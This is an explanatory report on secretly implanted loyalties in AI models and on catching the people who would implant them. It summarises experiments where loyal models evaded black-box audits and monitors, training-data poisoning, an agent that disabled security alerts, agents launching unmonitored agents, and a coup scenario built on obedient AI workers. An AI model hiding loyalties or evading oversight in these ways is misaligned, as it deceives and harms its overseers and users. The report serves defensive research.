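# Exposing implanted AI loyalties through people: vetting, two-person rules and whistleblowers

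## What is an implanted loyalty, and why might testing the model miss it?

An implanted loyalty is a disposition that somebody deliberately and secretly puts into an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that the model advances one actor's interests. That actor, the principal, may be a person, a company or a state. Most of the literature calls this a "secret loyalty". Researchers built the first experimental models with narrow loyalties of this kind only in 2026. Interest in the subject has grown as people hand more work to AI models. In *AI Integrity*, the policy researchers Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They suggest that a compromised model used for government work could, for example, underrate an adversary's strength in an intelligence assessment or insert weaknesses into the code of critical infrastructure.

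*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors, users or other people the model affects.

A loyalty that isn't secret is open bias. A company may instruct its chatbot to recommend the company's own products and announce that it does so. Customers may dislike this, but they can allow for it. Even an unannounced bias is effectively open if it shows up in answers to ordinary questions. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias, such as consistent sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations find it fairly easily.

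Misalignment is accidental when training produces behaviour that the developer did not want and nobody intended. OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) mentions an AI agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. A saboteur would want the same outcome, but according to OpenAI nobody had planned it.

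Researchers disagree about whether a backdoor counts as an implanted loyalty. In a classic backdoor, the model responds to a fixed trigger, such as a password in the text, with a fixed action, and otherwise behaves normally. Banerjee and Aarne treat backdoors as a separate category and reserve "secret loyalty" for a model that schemes for its principal across many situations without a trigger. They judged that the models of the time still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but thought models might soon acquire them. Kwon and colleagues prefer to place both on a single spectrum, based on how broad the circumstances are that activate the loyalty and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do for the principal. On their view, a password-triggered backdoor that serves someone is a very narrow implanted loyalty.

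The wider usage is more convenient for catching the people responsible, because somebody has to implant the loyalty whether it is a password or a broad allegiance. The difference matters a lot for testing, though. A model with a password will look ordinary to an auditor who never finds it, while one that looks for chances to act on its allegiance in every conversation gives the auditor far more behaviour to find.

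A case from July 2025 shows how hard it can be to infer intention from behaviour. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended, and said it emerged from the model's knowledge of its own origins. Kwon and colleagues, who recount the case, do not say whether anyone meant it to happen. They use it to illustrate what undisclosed conduct tied to one principal can look like in a released product. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 had no implanted loyalty. If someone at the company had secretly arranged the same behaviour, it would have had one, even though its answers could have been identical. The difference lies in what people did and intended while making the model.

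### How developers train a model and auditors examine it

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Developers first train the model on vast amounts of internet text, adjusting the weights until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting base model has no default personality. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* compares it to a supercharged autocomplete that imitates the author of whatever text it receives. In further training, called post-training, the model learns to play one character all the time, typically a friendly assistant. Developers train it with example conversations, rewards for answers that score well, and written descriptions of the character they want.

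An insider is anyone with authorised access to the developer's models, training data, code or systems, from a contractor to the chief executive. A training change is any change to data, code, reward, instructions or weights that can affect how the released model behaves. Insiders make these changes constantly as part of their jobs, and a malicious change has to pass as a routine one.

The malicious change is hard to see once training is over. Conventional software consists of explicit instructions, so a reviewer can search for the offending line, but a trained model has no such line. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned examples (training examples someone planted to produce a bad behaviour) can systematically bias a model without leaving obvious traces in the finished system.

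A model audit examines a model for hidden goals. In a black-box audit, the auditor works only with the model's answers. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also study the model's weights and activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes on the way from a question to an answer. Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to brain activity, in that they encode what the model is thinking but are hard to decode. Auditors with enough access may also inspect the training data.

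No black-box audit is exhaustive. OpenAI concedes that a developer cannot test a model in every situation it might meet and has to rely on samples and proxies. Some failures are too rare to turn up in routine use, or need conditions that no existing test covers. Models also recognise tests, and they get better at it with each generation. This can make a model look worse as well as better. In one OpenAI study, models that often guessed at a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. All these difficulties arise with accidental faults, but an implanted loyalty adds another, because the person who put it there could choose trigger conditions that auditors are unlikely to test.

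### What auditors found when the loyalty was certainly there

To measure how often audits miss a loyalty, researchers need models known to have one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, loyal to one particular politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged extreme and harmful acts. Otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. In tests, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, at every model size. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations when the condition was absent or a different politician was involved instead.

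Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. They used five "static" techniques, meaning that the prompts were fixed in advance. The auditor questioned the model directly, wrote the opening of its answer for it to continue, wrote the opening of its private notes for it to continue, used it as a bare text predictor, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times, giving 30 answers for every combination of model, technique and level.

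| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | As at level 2, and who the principal is | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 18% on the 7-billion model |

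The zero results are solid, covering seven loyal models and 3,150 answers, including four variants that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison, though only ten different prompts were used for each technique at each level. The result at level 3 is the most striking because the auditors knew what kind of situation would trigger the loyalty and still found nothing. Knowing the principal helped more. The 17% came from direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model, with five answers out of 30, while several other combinations of model and technique stayed at zero. On three variants whose training data held a much smaller share of loyal examples, no technique did better than one answer in 30.

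Even a 17% rate is useful, because an auditor can repeat a question as often as the budget allows, and a single clear admission would justify a proper search. This only works if the auditor already suspects the right politician.

An automated auditor, Petri, did no better at the lower levels. Petri uses one AI model to hold whole conversations with another, adapting as it goes. It ran 20 audits for each model and level, and the loyal behaviour never appeared at levels 1 to 3. With full knowledge, Petri drew it out in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model's size. But the smallest Qwen model without any loyalty training also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, because the prompts at that level were extreme enough to produce them even without an implanted loyalty.

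Auditors can partly overcome this by comparing results for different principals. Lamerton and Roger repeated the full-knowledge audit of the 7-billion model with four other politicians in the principal's place. The static techniques produced loyal answers 4% to 8% of the time for these politicians, against 18% for the true principal. An auditor who suspects a particular principal can therefore test that suspicion. Running the same comparison for every plausible principal and condition would take too much computing to be practical, so a tip that names the principal would help an auditor a great deal.

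The experiment shows that a competent black-box audit can miss an implanted loyalty, but no one has measured how often that would happen with a frontier model. The test models were small by the standards of late 2026, and their loyalty was especially narrow and did not appear reliably outside the conversations designed to show it. That narrowness partly explains why the audits missed it, and it would also limit the harm. A broader loyalty might be easier to catch, but Lamerton and Roger had modest resources, and they expect that an attacker with more could make a loyalty that works more dependably.

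### Inspecting the data and the model's interior

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each training set from 1 to 5 for how concerning they looked. When loyal examples made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were loyal examples. When they made up a sixteenth, three of the five top-rated conversations were, and when they made up a thirty-second, one of three was. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and call data monitoring a primary line of defence.

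The numbers are so small that one conversation more or less would change the result. At the lowest share, two of the three alarms were false, so somebody has to be willing to follow up alarms that are mostly false. Real training sets are also far larger, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that small amounts of poisoned content become harder to find by sampling or by hand as the sets grow. Lamerton and Roger, as well as Kwon and colleagues, add that some harmful training data looks innocent to any reader. Kwon and colleagues also point out that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitors that watch a model in use. The same worry applies to a data filter if the people who run it are the people it ought to catch.

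White-box audits have a better record, although Lamerton and Roger did not try any. In a blind exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, one side trained models with hidden objectives and the other side tried to find them with varying degrees of access. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods that used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into parts a person can label, could recover the objective, while direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions. Kwon and colleagues describe direct questioning's success in that work as "mixed", so the 0% figure deserves some caution. The objectives were generic and served no particular principal.

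Auditing tools have since improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that trains one model to describe another's activations in ordinary words, and a further model to rebuild the activations from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must have captured. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool outperformed those without it, and they could succeed without seeing the training data. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also exposed cases where the model had recognised a test but not mentioned it.

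Even so, Anthropic does not rely entirely on such methods. Lindsey (2026), writing for the company's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a black-box monitor to read. A day earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

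Some researchers are more hopeful. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In October 2026 he said that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding some of what a neuron does will not easily guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may play a different part in combination with others. This matters for detecting loyalties because every capable model contains information about leading politicians, and Kwon and colleagues say it may be difficult to tell ordinary knowledge about a person from a disposition to serve that person. A narrow loyalty may be even harder to detect.

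### Watching the people instead

Kwon and colleagues call the threat neglected but tractable, and they propose five directions for research on its technical side: build more test models, measure existing defences against them, study which attacks are feasible, protect the monitoring infrastructure, and learn to detect and remove a loyalty afterwards. Without better tools, people could probably catch little by inspecting the finished model, since an outside inspector with a checklist would see no more than Lamerton and Roger's auditors did. But in the months before, somebody has to choose or write the data, or change the code or the reward, inside an organisation with colleagues and records. People may be able to observe that work even if nobody can detect the loyalty in the finished model. Kwon and colleagues also go beyond technical measures, advising developers to trust nobody by default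 with access to the training process, including executives.

Developers have said little in public about why they consider the danger small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, claims that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low" and spends less than a page on the subject. It argues that a capable backdoor is hard to insert undetected and that few people would have a motive. Both reasons depend partly on which people have access, who is watching them and what they want.

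People might expose an attempt in three ways, and how much each can do depends partly on how many people it takes to implant a loyalty. Vetting means checking a person's background and conduct before an employer grants access, and in some schemes for as long as the access lasts. Multi-party authorization is a rule, enforced by the computer system, that an action such as a training change needs approval from at least two people. When the required number is two, it is called a two-person rule. A witness, meaning someone outside the plot who comes across a trace of it, may become a whistleblower by reporting the suspicion to somebody who can act on it. The witness might also be able to give the principal's name, which the black-box auditors lacked.

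## How many people would it take, and is that number falling?

The number of people needed to implant a loyalty in an AI model depends on the stage of development at which it is done. Some would be participants who know the purpose. Others might help unknowingly, for example by running a job or approving a dataset they believe is routine, which also makes them potential witnesses.

At least one case involved no insiders. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 on it. Banerjee and Aarne recount that users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Vetting DeepSeek's staff would not have prevented this, because none of them took part.

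Planting a useful loyalty probably requires someone with access, though planting a backdoor does not always. Pliny's backdoor served no principal and worked for anyone who knew about it. An outsider who plants text on the internet cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters or what the model learns from it, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such indirect methods could produce a sophisticated loyalty. They are less reassuring about how much text an attacker would need. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 planted documents were enough for a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the number hardly grew with the size of the model.

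### Who can change a model, and who would see it

| Stage | Who can change it | Who would ordinarily see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text for the first training | Anyone who publishes online; staff who gather and filter the text | Staff who run the filters, although they can read only a tiny sample |
| Later fine-tuning | Researchers and engineers who prepare the examples; outside data suppliers and paid raters | Teammates who work with the same data |
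| Reward and written instructions | Staff who design the scoring or edit the description of the model's character | Potentially many employees, and users who extract the instructions |
| Choosing the main version | Leads of several research teams | Those teams and the people who test the candidates |
| Release | Senior officers and committees; engineers who install the weights | Evaluation, security and operations staff |

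In the 2025 post *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee inferred much of this from how a company probably operates, so the permissions at a real developer may differ.

Fine-tuning looks like the weakest point. Most of the data is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access, but an insider has far more control over the result than someone planting text on the internet. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies filter this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from outsiders more than from employees. The paid raters, whose judgements of the model's answers feed into the reward, are a less likely route. Banerjee thinks it unlikely that an attacker could corrupt enough of them, since they are anonymous and the attempt would leave a paper trail.

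Written instructions are much harder to hide. Developers place a text called the system prompt before every conversation, and anyone who opened the file could read a sentence telling the model to favour somebody. The attacker would have to stop everyone except allies from reading it and stop users from coaxing the model into repeating it, which Banerjee thinks is implausible. He recommends that only the alignment team be able to edit the longer document that describes the model's character, but that many employees be able to read it. Many people could then notice a planted instruction, and only a few could have written it.

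An engineer can often alter a private copy of a model without attracting much attention, but that copy does little for a principal. Banerjee thinks the attacker's key bottleneck is getting the company to adopt the altered model as its main version. Switching the main model is expensive, so he expects a company to want broad agreement before it accepts one team's candidate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a process consistent with this. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build infrastructure to test it at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behaviour before integrating it into a core training run. These steps bring in people from outside the original team, but those people mostly want to know whether the model improved, and a model with an implanted loyalty may well have improved.

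Somebody could try to avoid the need for agreement by replacing the approved weights with others. This changes the file, and a comparison with its checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, would reveal the swap. The company has to make that comparison, and somebody other than the attacker has to look at the result. (Approval rules for each stage raise questions of their own about who may approve what.)

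Later training can remove a loyalty implanted early, and an early change gives more people a chance to notice it. An attacker might therefore have to act more than once, risking exposure each time.

The right-hand column of the table overstates the number of useful witnesses, because some poisoned data looks innocent. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer in which an AI reviewer knew exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would cause, but still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. A human colleague would hardly do better by reading them, but might notice what someone does with the data. Banerjee points out that changing training text after it has been filtered would itself be unusual, and somebody who notices this needn't understand what the new text does.

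### Four kinds of attacker

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity. They rate insiders as "moderately likely" to try. States have strong motives, large budgets and a history of sabotaging industrial and nuclear technology. Insiders have access and know where the monitoring has gaps, but they risk prison. The two categories overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try, but with a poorer chance of success. These ratings are judgements about motives and means, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

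**A lone engineer** has hands-on access to data, training code and weights, and attracts less attention than an executive. Cost is not much of an obstacle. Banerjee estimated in 2025 that training a very simple backdoor would cost about $30 at commercial prices, and assumed that a sophisticated loyalty would cost at least a hundred times as much, which is still only thousands of dollars. Lamerton and Roger's paper on narrowly loyal models has just two authors, but they worked on openly available models and had nobody to hide from. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the technical work needed for a flexible loyalty made it very difficult at the time to put one into a prominent model without anyone noticing, though they thought a narrow backdoor might well be possible. Banerjee likewise wrote in May 2026 that the job was probably too hard for an individual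 researcher without a lot of help from AI.

**An employee recruited by a foreign state** needs no more colleagues than the lone engineer, but has an organisation's support. Davidson and colleagues think major powers will probably have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and that a few could accomplish a great deal with the support of a large hacking operation and a research programme. A plot like this might involve dozens of people, but nearly all of them would be abroad, beyond the reach of the company's vetting and reporting channels, and there might be only one inside the company. The law is clearer in this case. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies when a foreign government is involved, whereas nobody has tested in court whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

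**A small group that includes a senior technical lead** has an advantage over the other two because the lead can assign the work, explain why it is needed and argue for the resulting model when the teams choose a main version. Colleagues who would question an odd request from a junior engineer may assume that the lead has a reason. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system, but they concede that this concentrates power in the few researchers who do, which can help such a group.

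**A chief executive** has the most authority of the four attackers and probably the least recent practice at training models. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that ought to catch them. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. All three frauds needed subordinates, and all three became public. At present, a chief executive would also need at least one capable engineer, and possibly several, to make a secretly loyal model, so the most powerful attacker may need the most accomplices.

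Researchers disagree about which of these to fear most. Davidson and colleagues rank leaders of AI projects above government officials and foreign adversaries, while Banerjee and Aarne rank states first. They disagree partly because they have different periods in mind. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with a future in which AI systems have replaced most of the staff. By May 2026, Banerjee named both company leaders and states as his greatest concerns.

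In the same month he estimated that an auditor would have to consider about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran; senior officials in the United States and allied governments; and the leaders of the AI companies. Counting every technical insider with access to training infrastructure adds another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority. These estimates cover the people a loyalty might serve, not the people needed to implant one, and a single engineer might make a model loyal to a head of state they have never met.

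Banerjee considers either 25 or 2,000 possible principals few enough to check one by one. Lamerton and Roger's five fixed techniques took 150 answers to test one model for loyalty to one principal. Repeating that for 25 principals takes 3,750 answers, and for 2,000 it takes 300,000, which a developer could easily afford. But in that experiment the techniques seldom revealed the loyalty, even with the right name. The figure of 25 also seems low for four hostile governments, the US government, its allies and several companies, and it leaves out investors, rival firms and anybody else with enough money to bribe an engineer.

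### How much of the work AI already does

These estimates all assume that people do most of the work, which is less true each month. The share of Anthropic's merged code written by its model Claude rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was above 90% by November.

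Because writing code is only one part of research, Anthropic also measures how independently Claude works, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were at work on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

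In mid-August, agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In October each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays a day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents working unaided succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

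People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's staff credited people with every core idea they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, but those working on the later stages of training still credited only people. For now, a secret change to those later stages would alter work that human specialists understand and regard as their own.

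These figures don't translate directly into a number of witnesses. If agents write 90% of the code, a company might still employ just as many engineers, each supervising more of it. But each engineer now sees less of the work. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that people review between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. They estimate that monitors passed on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts from OpenAI's coding agents for review.

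A plot may also not resemble what those monitors are designed to detect. OpenAI describes its system as a monitor for misalignment, but an agent that carries out a corrupt engineer's request is doing what the engineer wants.

According to OpenAI's September post, several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. This is a less obvious loss. Someone from outside the project would sometimes look at the data during these sessions and ask what it was for, even though the sessions weren't set up to catch saboteurs, and an engineer who takes a problem to an agent avoids that question.

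Other changes add potential witnesses. The workweeks OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through both hiring and transfers. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A dozen outsiders who can open any record and whose careers do not depend on the chief executive might be more useful as witnesses than a much larger number of engineers who each see a fragment of the work. That would depend on whether "comparable" access includes the training data and the instructions given to agents.

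### A chief executive with no accomplices

Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company first replaces many of its researchers with AI systems that obey its leadership. The chief executive then directs those systems, instead of engineers who might refuse or talk, to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, "without any humans knowing". That generation builds loyal successors, until governments and armed forces are using models that serve the executive.

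The scenario has three demanding conditions. First, the AI workers must be good enough to do all of the research, including whatever it takes to hide the result. Second, they must be willing to do it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and note that other models might detect and oppose a first attempt. If that training works, the executive still faces potential objectors, though they are now AI systems instead of people. But developers also keep versions of their models without the usual refusals, and access to these is one of Banerjee's reasons for worrying about executives and technical leads. Third, few people must be left overseeing development, since human overseers could still catch the attempt, as Davidson and colleagues accept.

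Banerjee focused on the last condition in 2025. He argued that if AI can do only part of the research, an attacker may find it too risky to act because "too many humans in the loop" could blow the whistle. An attacker who moves early may also have to repeat the work for each new generation of models. A patient attacker would wait until an AI system could do all of the work.

This fits with Davidson and colleagues' scenario because it describes an earlier stage of the same process. The companies' own figures indicate that they are at that earlier stage now. But Banerjee's reason for holding off applies only to attackers who want a broad and lasting loyalty and can wait. It doesn't apply to a state that wants insecure code in one kind of government system next year, or to an engineer who expects automation to end their access.

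It is uncertain how long the earlier stage will last. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to take people out of the loop completely between 2027 and 2028, and they cite OpenAI's September post. But OpenAI's target in that post, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

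They make a better point about averages. A company could report that AI leads a quarter of its research even though AI leads every task in one particular line of work. Automating that one line of work might be enough for an insider to implant a loyalty, if its output goes into the main model and the people who approve the transfer don't inspect it.

### Who keeps the record of what people ask for

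Even the lone executive has to tell the AI workers what to do. Banerjee argued in May 2026 that this makes an implanted loyalty easier to catch than accidental misalignment. The instructions have to be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work, and he thinks a person would struggle to disguise them. A company could then monitor what its people ask for, which remains at a human level however advanced the agents become, without having to understand everything the agents do.

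The instructions people type are easier to review than an agent's output, because an agent can turn a single request into more than anyone will ever read. People still give agents a lot of direction. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Stored instructions also keep their date and exact wording, whereas an accomplice may forget or lie.

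A request for a secretly loyal model may still be ambiguous, because a developer's own safety team has good reason to ask for such models to test its audits on. An insider could claim to be doing that work. Banerjee recommends that the company allow only named employees to do this research, and that it log and review what they do. A request from anyone else would then stand out, and the company could check a request from one of those employees against the project it was supposedly for. In 2025, Banerjee was less confident than in 2026 that the instructions would be readable, and considered that an attacker might try to conceal them.

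The company stores the record on its own systems, its staff decide how long to keep it, and its executives decide who may read it. This arrangement is strong against an engineer, whose employer holds the evidence, but weak against a chief executive. A person who can override security controls may be able to order an exemption from logging, restrict access on grounds of confidentiality, or appoint the reviewers.

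The recording is also incomplete. Every agent action on Anthropic's main internal platform passes through a monitor, but that figure doesn't include activity elsewhere. OpenAI reports monitoring in most deployments, and some of its agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Pistillo and colleagues add that neither company has published a test of how well its human reviewers spot problems in what reaches them.

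Outsiders have had limited success in getting access to internal records. The most extensive independent assessment so far was the evaluator METR's study of AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version, according to Pistillo and colleagues. METR was not looking for a plot, and companies have legitimate secrets. But an investigator who suspected a chief executive would need the records that the chief executive is best placed to withhold. Davidson and colleagues therefore want information security that holds up against senior executives. For instructions to AI systems, this would mean keeping a copy that nobody at the company can alter and that someone outside the chief executive's authority can search.

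### The count today and under full automation

Nobody has counted the people a real plot would need, so any range is an inference from who has access. For a narrow loyalty today, one person inside the company might be enough, acting alone or for a foreign state. A group with a technical lead might have two to five people. A chief executive would need at least one engineer and perhaps as many as five, for a total of two to six people. A broad loyalty that lasts through later training would take more people in each case, and how many more depends on how much of the work AI can already do.

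The witnesses are harder to estimate. About five people might notice a change to one team's fine-tuning data, such as a reviewer and the teammates who use the same data. If the altered model then has to be adopted, tested and released, 50 people could plausibly handle some trace of the change. Banerjee's 500 to 2,000 technical insiders are spread over several companies, so any one company would probably have at most a few hundred witnesses, and only a change as easy to read as a system prompt would have nearly that many.

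Under full automation, one participant who could command the AI workers would be enough for any of the four, and there might be no witnesses. If people still review flagged activity, keep the logs and approve releases, and if outside evaluators have real access, there might be ten or so witnesses.

The minimum number of participants is already about one, so it can hardly fall. For a chief executive, it could fall from two or more to one, leaving no accomplice who might confess. The number of witnesses could fall much further, from between five and 50 to between none and ten, depending largely on which jobs the company keeps for people.

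## Can vetting keep out the person who would do it?

One insider may be enough to implant a narrow loyalty, so an AI company has reason to vet the people it hires. Governments have long vetted staff who handle secrets, and most of the evidence on how well vetting works comes from those programs.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides protective measures into pre-trust measures, in-trust measures and foundations. Pre-trust measures come before the employer grants access. The employer checks the applicant's identity documents, criminal record, education and work history, and may also look for serious money trouble, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups. The US government judges candidates for a security clearance against 13 guidelines. These include allegiance, drug use, alcohol and finances, and three deal directly with foreign ties and outside activities (Herbig,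 2008, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*).

In-trust measures apply once a person has access. In continuous vetting, the employer keeps repeating some of the original checks. Software can monitor the company's systems for unusual behaviour or for confidential files leaving them, and a confidential channel lets colleagues and managers raise concerns. Employers can also support staff who are in trouble, which practitioners call aftercare. An employee who gets help with a debt, for example, has less need to take a bribe from abroad. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), a guide from Britain's protective security agency, lists personal problems, uncertain employment, poor management and ineffective grievance procedures among the factors that raise the risk of an insider act. It advises line managers to support vulnerable or disaffected employees before a problem becomes serious.

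The foundations are the governance and culture that the other measures depend on, including who runs the checks and whether anyone acts on the results.

Martin, who used to head the British agency, and Mercer describe personnel security as immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security. They call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" and say that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable signs that someone is becoming a threat.

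### Why rare offenders defeat a screening test

Even a fairly good test does badly when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The standard example is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning so that an examiner can try to infer whether the answers are lies. The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), imagined a government that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, it flags eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to spare nearly all the loyal employees, it flags only 41 people, but eight of the 10 spies pass. The Council assumed a more accurate test than the research supports.

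The sensitive setting wrongly flags 16% of loyal employees. Among 9,990 loyal employees and 10 disloyal ones, it would flag about 1,600 loyal people and 8 disloyal ones, or about 200 false alarms for each correct one.

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, one of whom intends to implant a loyalty, and that its vetting is as good as the polygraph in the example. The vetting will flag about 320 innocent people and has an 80% chance of flagging the offender. The chance that any one flagged person is the offender is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 320), or about 0.25%. Passing only lowers the chance that an employee is the offender from one in 2,000 to about one in 8,400.

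| People tested | Setting | Chance of flagging a given offender | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 officials, 10 of them spies | Sensitive | 80% | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 officials, 10 of them spies | Strict | 20% | 39 | 5% |
| 2,000 company staff, one offender | Sensitive | 80% | about 320 | 0.25% |
| 2,000 company staff, one offender | Strict | 20% | about 8 | 2.5% |
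| 50 staff with access, one offender | Sensitive | 80% | about 8 | 9% |

A flagged employee at the 2,000-person company would be more likely guilty than innocent only if the test wrongly flagged fewer than 0.04% of innocent staff, which is less than one person. In most years a company presumably has no such offender, and in those years every flag is false.

The 80% and 16% figures are for polygraphs, so they are only illustrative for background checks. But if practitioners don't yet know which signs predict betrayal, it would be optimistic to assume that background checks do much better. A company could combine several checks. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to expect that to help, but found no serious study of the idea. Doctors who screen for rare diseases often follow a weak test with a more accurate one, but the Council pointed out that no such follow-up exists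 for the polygraph. It advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, but never as grounds for action against the employee.

The Council also worried that the people with the most reason to beat the polygraph, such as trained spies, would be the best prepared to do so. Congress told the Department of Energy to take the Council's review, then still under way, into account when designing a new polygraph programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and abolishing it among the options.

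### What vetters could have seen in convicted spies

The US defence department's Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans caught spying. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 people who began spying between 1947 and 2015. At least 138, about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they started, so the government had already vetted them. The share was 75% among those who began before 1980 and 55% among those who began after 1989. It fell partly because the authorities now treat more kinds of offence as espionage, including some that involve no classified information.

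These figures do not give a failure rate for vetting, because the database leaves out the would-be spies whom vetting stopped. Spies need access to secrets, so most of those in the database would have held clearances even if vetting had stopped nine would-be spies for every one it let through.

Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that people seldom join an organisation already intending to harm it. NPSA likewise describes insider acts by employees who had no malicious intent when hired but whose loyalties later changed. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 cases. History News Network reported at the time that the study favoured paying attention to staff who already had clearances over focusing intensively on new applicants.

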